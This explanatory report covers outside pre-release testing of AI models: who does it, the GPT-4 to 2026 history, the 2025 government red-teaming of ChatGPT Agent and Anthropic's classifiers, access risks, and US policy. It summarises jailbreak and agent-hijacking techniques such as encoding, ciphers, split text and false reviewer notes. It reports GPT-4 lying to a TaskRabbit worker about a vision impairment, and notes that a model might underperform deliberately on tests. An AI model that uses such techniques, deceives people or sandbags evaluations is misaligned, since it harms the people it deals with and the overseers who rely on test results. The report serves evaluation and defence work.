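# Testing AI models with outside partners before release: how it is done for frontier and less-capable models

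## What pre-deployment testing is and who takes part

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model for risks before its developer releases it to the public. Some people use the term more strictly, for tests done before the developer's own staff start working with the model. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Since 2022 the largest developers have also let government institutes, non-profit research groups, security firms and occasionally competitors test their models.

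The models tested are mostly large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks with software tools. Developers do not program these abilities by hand, and they do not always know at first what their newest model can do (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*). They test it to find out.

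### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers help it perform as well as possible. A tester might copy a small shop's website onto an isolated computer, give the model ordinary hacking tools and see whether it reaches the customer records.

A safeguard test checks whether a model's protections withstand attempts to misuse it. Those protections include refusals trained into the model, filters that block certain requests, and monitoring for abuse. The tester might ask the shop's chatbot for another customer's home address, get a refusal, and try again while posing as the courier.

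A behaviour test checks what a model tends to do without being asked. For example, a tester might give the model a business plan with an obvious error in its figures and see whether it points out the error or praises the plan.

A single result can easily be misread. When a model refuses to attack the practice website, testers learn about its refusals but not its skill. Testers who want to measure capability therefore often ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with refusals or filters weakened or removed. Methods are also less settled for some tests than for others. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives detailed advice on testing capabilities and safeguards, but leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies.

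### Frontier and less-capable models

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of a pledge by sixteen companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition sets no fixed score, so a model can drop out of the category as more capable models appear.

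A frontier model can fall well behind newer ones in about a year, as OpenAI's o1 did on one common measure, the length of task a model can finish, counted in the time a human programmer would need for it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 (March 2023) could finish tasks of about 4 minutes, o1 (December 2024) 40 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) three hours, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) twelve hours.

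A less-capable model is clearly behind the frontier, whether because it is small, old, specialised or copied from a stronger one. Being less capable doesn't make a model safe, since it may still do everything that worried the testers of an earlier frontier model. Capability also doesn't determine whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, modify them and run the result. Developers publish the parameters of both strong and weak models.

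### The parties

The developer knows the model best, runs the internal tests, fixes what problems it can and decides on release. Outside tests can complement that work but do not replace it, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. The Forum says outsiders can check the developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Some outsiders review documents, some attack the model, and those doing an embedded assessment get employee-like access to the company.

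Government institutes bring knowledge to testing that no company has. The two that test most often are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI writes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that governments can use national security information when designing tests. It also stresses that an outside body has no stake in the product and can choose for itself which risks to examine.

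Non-profit evaluators are similarly detached from the product, and some have specialised for years in one kind of test. METR focuses on how well models act on their own over long tasks. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Apollo Research, another non-profit, tests for deception and deliberate underperformance.

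Security firms test a model's hacking ability or attack its protections, usually under contract. OpenAI, for example, names Irregular as one of its outside cybersecurity testing partners.

A rival developer has the machines and staff to repeat a large experiment, which most other outside testers lack. When OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, it asked outsiders to review its methods instead of repeating the work, because few organisations beyond the major laboratories had the necessary infrastructure and expertise, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). A rival also has a commercial interest in what it finds.

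The last tester in the chain is the business that builds a product on the model, though people often overlook it. The business chooses which tools and data to connect, and those choices can give the model abilities it lacked on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and tests released with GPT-4, describes a tester who linked the model to a literature search, a molecule search, a chemical synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether suppliers stocked a compound. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the combination found alternative chemicals that the tester could buy. Someone could have used the same set-up to look for substitutes for a dangerous compound. Only the business knows which tools its product will have, so it has to test the combination itself.

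### The course of one test

The fullest public description of how an outside test runs comes from the AI Security Institute. Its account, with OpenAI's contract terms added at the first and last steps, gives roughly this order:

1. **Contact and terms.** Developer and tester agree on the model, the risks to examine and the rules of confidentiality. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The British institute gives each major company and each exercise a code name.
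2. **Preparation.** Before the model arrives, the testers write and review their tests, choose the people or models to compare it with, and draft the form of the report.
3. **Access.** The developer supplies the model it plans to release and, ideally, a reduced-safeguard version. Its specialists explain how to get the best out of the model and share internal results.
4. **First pass.** Automated tests cover many areas within a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
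5. **Closer examination.** A surprising or worrying result leads to manual work by specialists for another week or two. A large jump in ability can justify several weeks of expert attacks and studies with human participants.
6. **Report.** The testers check their results and give them to the developer before release. The developer decides what to change, and one or both may publish a summary. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications first.

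The institute presented the graduated testing in steps 4 and 5 as an ideal it was still working towards. Tight release dates were the main difficulty.

### From GPT-4 to the 2026 agreements

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, law, nuclear risk and education. The company acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that this probably influenced what they looked for. Contracted cybersecurity specialists found that the model could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at exploiting them.

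The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the best-known part of the exercise, which tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more and set up further copies. In one task the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website, to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

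ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at copying themselves. This finding was limited because ARC could not give the model extra training for the task and did not have access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both the extra training and tests of the released version. ARC's testing team later became METR, which continued this work in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

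Governments became involved in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. Britain launched its institute there. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of what the participants agreed, does not require any company to hand over a model, and access came slowly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four major developers that had promised early access had not yet provided it.

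In the Seoul pledge, which followed in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to have outside testers attack their frontier models to look for severe threats. They also said they would consider the results of independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", which left each company to decide how much outside testing it wanted.

Anthropic and OpenAI's formal agreements with the US government were announced on 29 August 2024. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the US standards agency NIST, the companies would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, CAISI's predecessor within NIST, planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. That autumn, the two institutes published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pillay reported that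 the American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, shows what such an exercise produces. The institutes ran separate tests in three domains: hacking, biology, and software and AI development. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the Americans with the first, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with the second. For comparison the institutes used four reference models, two from OpenAI and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives these scores:

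| Test | Institute | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level challenges, from a set of 47 | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The US AI Safety Institute found that o1 did about as well as the best reference models on multiple-choice biology research questions, and better when it had specialist software. The UK AI Safety Institute published nothing on biology.

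The institutes concluded that o1 was broadly on a par with the reference models, apart from some extra skill in cryptography. It led them in the American hacking test and trailed them in the other, but its lead was only four challenges out of forty, and NIST cautioned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The test version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adapt their harness, the software that gives a model its tools and repeated attempts. They warned that a version better at using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

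OpenAI received the findings before it released o1 on 5 December. The public did not see them until 18 December, because OpenAI's system card mentioned the institutes' tests but left out the results.

Access improved the following year. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. ARC had not had access to the final version of GPT-4. In 2025 the British government institute also replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one was renamed CAISI.

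On 5 May 2026, a month before an executive order on government access to new models, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The new agreements cover testing before and after release and allow work in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with reduced or no safeguards, and that evaluators from across the government may take part. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed the new agreements, including some of unreleased leading models.

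## Why developers are advised to test with outsiders

Government institutes, academics and developers all recommend outside testing. The AI Security Institute calls independent evaluations "a critical part of incentivising best efforts at improving safety". OpenAI says these evaluations protect it against blind spots and "self-confirmation". The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, is more reserved. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and considers it particularly valuable when a model's abilities approach a level that could enable severe harm.

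*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recommendation, that auditors examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain work if developers followed the advice.

### The arguments

One argument for outside testing is that a developer earns nothing from a model it holds back. Its staff therefore have a reason to be lenient, perhaps without noticing, when they choose which risks to examine, how hard to push the model and what score counts as worrying. A tester with no stake in the release lacks that reason. Brundage and colleagues add that companies "checking their own homework" have a mixed record in other industries, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food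 supply chains.

The premise that outsiders have no stake in the result is doubtful. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though it never makes payment depend on the result, and many evaluators need a developer's goodwill to get access again. A rival also has a stake, but it might gain from finding faults.

Outsiders with different training may also think of attacks that the developer's team missed. A team that designs both a safeguard and its tests can easily carry the same assumptions into both, so its tests leave out any attack it did not imagine. Outsiders add less when their approach is similar to the developer's. A team that runs the same public question sets, for example, mostly checks the developer's existing results. Repeating the developer's tests can still help. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repetition often reveals subtle problems, such as mistakes in the original set-up,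 biased scoring, or results that change when testers slightly reword a question.

Some of the knowledge needed for testing is hard to find inside AI companies. A developer can't easily judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, because much of the relevant information is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, on a filter that detects attempts to misuse its Claude models for nuclear purposes. The company already uses the filter on Claude's traffic, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*.

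Biology raises a similar problem, although less of the knowledge is secret. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. It also asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version that answered every request, and to rate how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Outsiders' knowledge is a strong reason to include them in tests for weapons and professional hacking, but a weaker one for something like flattery, where they hold no secrets.

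Shared tests should also make models comparable. If each developer uses its own set-up, a customer can't tell whether a higher score reflects a more capable model or an easier test. An institute can rule out the second explanation by running the same tests on every developer's models. The British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

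So far these comparisons are rough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. The AI Security Institute is unsure how much effort to spend adapting its set-up to each model, because uneven effort can distort a comparison. This problem arose in the 2024 tests of o1, when the model struggled to call tools.

The last argument is that outside testing makes safety claims more credible to users, insurers and governments, who have to rely on them but can't check them. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not be enough, because some details should stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can study confidential material and publish only the conclusion.

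The reliability of that conclusion depends on the auditor's access and freedom to publish, both of which are now limited. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims that a model will stay under human control.

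### What government testers found in 2025

The most detailed public evidence for these arguments comes from work that CAISI and UK AISI did with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025.

CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and uses websites for a person, including sites where that person has logged in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that early access helped CAISI understand how the system worked, and that CAISI attacked the product after its release in July. CAISI found two new security flaws that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

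CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. At first it thought they were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections would block an attack. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

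This case supports the argument that outside testers are useful because they bring different methods. CAISI's team combined expertise in software security and machine learning. A software security specialist alone might have stopped after finding two flaws that seemed harmless, and a machine-learning specialist alone might never have found them. The case is weaker evidence for testing before release, because people were already using the product when CAISI attacked it.

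In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, before OpenAI released them in July and August. OpenAI gave the testers unfinished versions of its safeguards, models with certain protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

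The testers searched for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past a model's protections on a wide range of harmful requests. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards after each round, and the testers attacked again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, correct how it enforced its rules and retrain some of its filters. Some of the faults they found had let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI does not say how long the fixes took.

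By the end, universal attacks were still possible, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned an ordinary user who tried the same thing. The results are harder to interpret because the testers had inside information and protected accounts. Real attackers would have had neither, so some of the faults the testers found might have stayed out of their reach.

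At Anthropic, both institutes tested Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that the company uses to detect and block jailbreaks. They attacked several versions, including some on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists these examples:

| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| False notes, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the content, got past the filters | Fixed the flaw |
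| A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges by encoding them | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness |
| Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests | Improved detection of disguised text |
| Harmful text passed when testers split it into innocent-looking pieces | Improved the filters |
| An automated system turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the finding to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

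The encoded jailbreak had the largest consequences, because Anthropic decided that blocking that one attack would not be enough. The company says the testers found weaknesses before and after release, but doesn't say when they found each one or how quickly it fixed them.

Almost everything publicly known about this work comes from the two companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed on 25 September that the work had taken place and, like the AI Security Institute, referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The findings are believable because the companies had little reason to invent faults in their own products. The claim that the repairs worked warrants more caution, although OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered its safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

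Neither company says which of these faults its own staff had missed. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards. Without a comparison between those tests and the government's, it's hard to say how much the government testers added.

### Security risks of access

Each additional tester is another route by which an unreleased model could leak. Hurel and colleagues examined this danger with 39 experts, among them staff of developers, evaluators and governments. They rated how much different kinds of access contribute to different risks. Some of their ratings are below, with a dash where they gave none:

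| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| See test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Read the model's internal parameters | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Change the model's internal parameters | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |

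Even letting someone question a model carries some risk of theft, because a person who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. The ratings are expert judgements that the paper calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, which did not cover government testers or open-weight models.

Past incidents show that giving outsiders access to a model can lead to leaks or unauthorised access, though they don't show how often testing is to blame. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised people reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access meant for a contractor, who may not have been involved in testing.

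Hurel and colleagues conclude that developers and testers should agree on controls that fit the risk, and reject blanket restrictions. Developers can limit each tester to the access the task requires, set passwords to expire automatically, and keep the model's parameters where nobody can copy them. Testers can screen their staff and destroy data afterwards. Contracts can require both sides to report a breach.

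These controls work well for tests that only require asking the model questions, but less well for tests that change the model's parameters, because those tests need the access that the experts considered most dangerous. For those tests, a developer can run the experiment itself and let outsiders review its methods, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though this makes the testing somewhat less independent.

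### Lost time

Thorough testing can take weeks, and a developer racing its competitors may not want to wait. This pressure could weaken even compulsory testing. Under one proposed US framework, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this rule would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

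Developers can save time by starting early. UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards for months during development, and the tests were not tied to any single launch. OpenAI now thinks such continuing work can be more useful than one-off tests before release. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to the risk. For models far from dangerous abilities, it suggests a limited check of the developer's own work.

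Leaving outside testing until after release worked for ChatGPT Agent, because the product ran on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI could fix its flaws for all users at once. It works less well when a weakness forces the developer to redesign its safeguards, and it fails for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Anthropic has nevertheless kept one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of UK AISI's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute can still find problems after release, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

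### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, which makes some companies cautious about working with competitors. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public. Lawfare suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would draw attention from regulators.

The issue became more prominent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development together and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company did not need to wait for an exemption. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and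 Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they allege an illegal agreement to slow progress, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their complaint is not about the companies testing each other's models.

Companies that want to test together have little official guidance. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them, and are now considering new ones. A Senate bill would let developers defend themselves in court by showing that they had collaborated in good faith and only to address certain AI security risks. Its supporters say legal uncertainty discourages joint testing (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). Schnabel and Crane also argue that the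 bill would help (*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, 2026).

The Trump administration opposes a broad antitrust exemption. It called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, implying that they wanted protection from competitors. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The Chamber asked about slowing the release of new abilities, so the experts' answers apply only indirectly to testing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

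The problem hardly arises for most outside testing, because government institutes, non-profits and security firms don't compete with the developer. Sharing test results is very different from agreeing to slow down, but rivals have more reason to be careful, because a company that tests a competitor's unreleased model learns something about the competitor's plans.

### A passed test is not a certificate

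The AI Security Institute says the science is "too nascent" for outside tests to certify that a model is safe, though the public may take a good result as proof that it is. Part of the difficulty is that an attack can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. CAISI could easily have dismissed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent if it had stopped before trying them together with agent hijacking.

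A model that passes every test may still produce many harmful answers after release. Suppose testers send a model 300 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses them all. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of trials to find the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence. Here that is 1%, so a million similar requests could still produce 10,000 harmful answers. Real attackers may succeed more often, because they keep rewording their requests until one works instead of choosing them at random.

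Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. They want each audit to state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

Testers who find no fault can still usefully report how long they tried, what access they had, which attacks they left out and how much effort the best attempts took. OpenAI's account of the later attacks on its biological safeguards includes some of this information.

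## Deciding which models to test and how thoroughly

A large developer may release several models a year and update each of them many times. Outside testers can't spend weeks on every version. To decide which models get a full examination, a quick check or no outside testing, developers and governments mainly look at five factors: the computing power used in training, the model's scores on tests of dangerous abilities, its similarity to a model already tested, the form of release, and the setting in which people will use it.

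The computing power used to train a model, its abilities and its uses are indirect signals of risk, and they become available at different times. A developer knows the computing power before training starts, can't measure the abilities until the model exists, and may never learn about some of the uses.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs roughly

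6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

This model would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but fall far short of 10²⁶, the usual American figure. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the earlier federal threshold used 10²⁶, as did California's failed bill SB 1047 and a bill now before Congress.

Compute is a practical measure because developers can calculate it before training, which leaves time to book testers, and because it depends on expensive hardware that is hard to hide. But De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". A company can arrange its training to stay just under the limit, or add a short round of further training that uses little compute but gives the model new abilities.

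Better training methods gradually make any fixed limit on training compute less useful. Suppose they halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train would take 5 × 10²⁵ two years later, so it would fall under the American limit despite being just as capable. Lowering the limit would catch it, along with many harmless models. A training limit also doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering, which can raise its performance considerably.

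A very large amount of training compute is therefore a good reason to arrange outside tests early, but a small amount is a weaker reason to skip them, because it doesn't show that a model is safe.

### Measured capability

Testing for dangerous abilities addresses the actual concern more directly. A developer can run a few days of hacking and biology tests, then call in outsiders if the model scores near a level the developer finds worrying. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous level of ability is a firmer basis for reviewing models than the one in President Biden's 2023 order.

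A quick test determines whether a model gets a thorough one, so if the quick test understates the model's ability, nobody does the work that would reveal the mistake. This can happen because of a fault in the harness or poor elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out the model's full ability. The model might also underperform deliberately. And a benchmark covers only its own subject, so a good hacking test won't identify a model that is unusually helpful to someone making a toxin.

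Timing is another weakness, though a manageable one. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out voluntary rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training or before more people get access. Worrying results should lead to a broader assessment.

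### Similarity to a model already tested

A developer that has thoroughly tested one model can save effort on closely related models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company shows that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

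The Code turns this idea into a test. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

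The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. An update might therefore qualify on biological weapons risk, where nothing has changed, but not on hacking. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

A reference model must normally have been through the Code's full assessment. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify, even without any outside testing, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

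Updates that each look negligible can also add up. If ten updates each raise a model's hacking score by 3% of its previous value, the last version scores 34% higher than the original (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The Code limits this drift if the developer keeps comparing new versions with the same reference model, but its wording leaves some doubt about whether an update that skipped outside testing can become the reference for the next one. A developer can avoid the problem by always comparing a new version with the last one that outsiders tested in full.

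### Form of release

How a model will be released affects how much testing it should have beforehand, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. Users can also train the refusals out of the model, often cheaply, and share the altered copy. Testers should therefore assume that an attacker will face no safeguards, and concentrate on what the model can do after further training.

This is a strong reason to test a capable open-weight model more thoroughly before release than a comparable closed one, but a weak reason to spend weeks testing an open-weight model that can do nothing dangerous, particularly if its developer is a university group with no testing budget.

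### Setting of use

The same model is more dangerous when it has a company's passwords and a command line than when it is summarising meeting notes. The Code therefore requires tests to reflect the tools and software the developer expects people to use with the model. The number of users also matters, because a rare failure can happen many times across millions of conversations.

Those expectations may be wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists the difficulty of predicting use and misuse among the main obstacles to outside assessment. A general-purpose model is used in many settings, and customers will connect it to things its developer never considered. De Mooy adds that some risks arise when several models work together, share tools and pass on permissions, while current US policy places obligations on individual models.

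A developer can reasonably add tests because it expects a risky use, but it should be more reluctant to drop tests because it expects a harmless one, unless the product prevents other uses. A hospital that buys a model for scheduling can block the model's access to patient records, but the developer can't promise that every customer will do the same.

### The US order and the unpublished framework

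Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model is classed as a "covered frontier model" based on its measured hacking ability. The order told several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for this ability and set the level at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

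Under the White House executive order on frontier AI, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days. According to the order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), this period comes before the model's release to "other trusted partners", selected organisations that get it early, so the public release may come later. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Participation is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing, though the government used export controls that same month to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

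Because the benchmark covers only hacking, a model with dangerous biological knowledge and ordinary hacking skills could fall below the threshold. CAISI's separate agreements with developers might still lead to a biology test, but the order doesn't provide for one.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August and showed it to a group of companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced models.

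All of this comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them, so the details may be incomplete. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the group's lawsuit, filed on 1 September, to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies.

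#### A threshold that developers can't check

Secrecy has some justification, because a published benchmark would reveal to hostile governments which abilities worry the United States, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't plan for it. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster advised companies to assess whether their current or planned models might qualify, but a company that has seen neither the benchmark nor the framework can only guess or ask the government.

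Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that companies left out of the briefing will stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them.

De Mooy proposes a compromise modeled on export controls, where the government has long published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, the government could publish a rough screen based on compute or capability and the kinds of ability that lead to a review, but keep the test questions classified. Developers could then predict before training ends whether a model will need a review.

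Errors are also hard to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It suggests using research centres that the government already funds as independent assessors. Using them would add time and cost, but they have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

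#### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework's most questionable feature is that it exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that these models don't yet match the best closed American ones, which is one argument for leaving them out. Another is that many of the strongest come from China. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, says a voluntary American review "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

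He is probably right about the Chinese developers, who have little reason to take part. But his point doesn't justify exempting an American developer of a strong open-weight model. Early review would be especially valuable for such a model because its release can't be undone.

Some developers of open-weight models don't welcome the exemption either. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some are unsure whether they could submit a model, and fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, which could end the exemption.

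### When the EU Code requires outside evaluators

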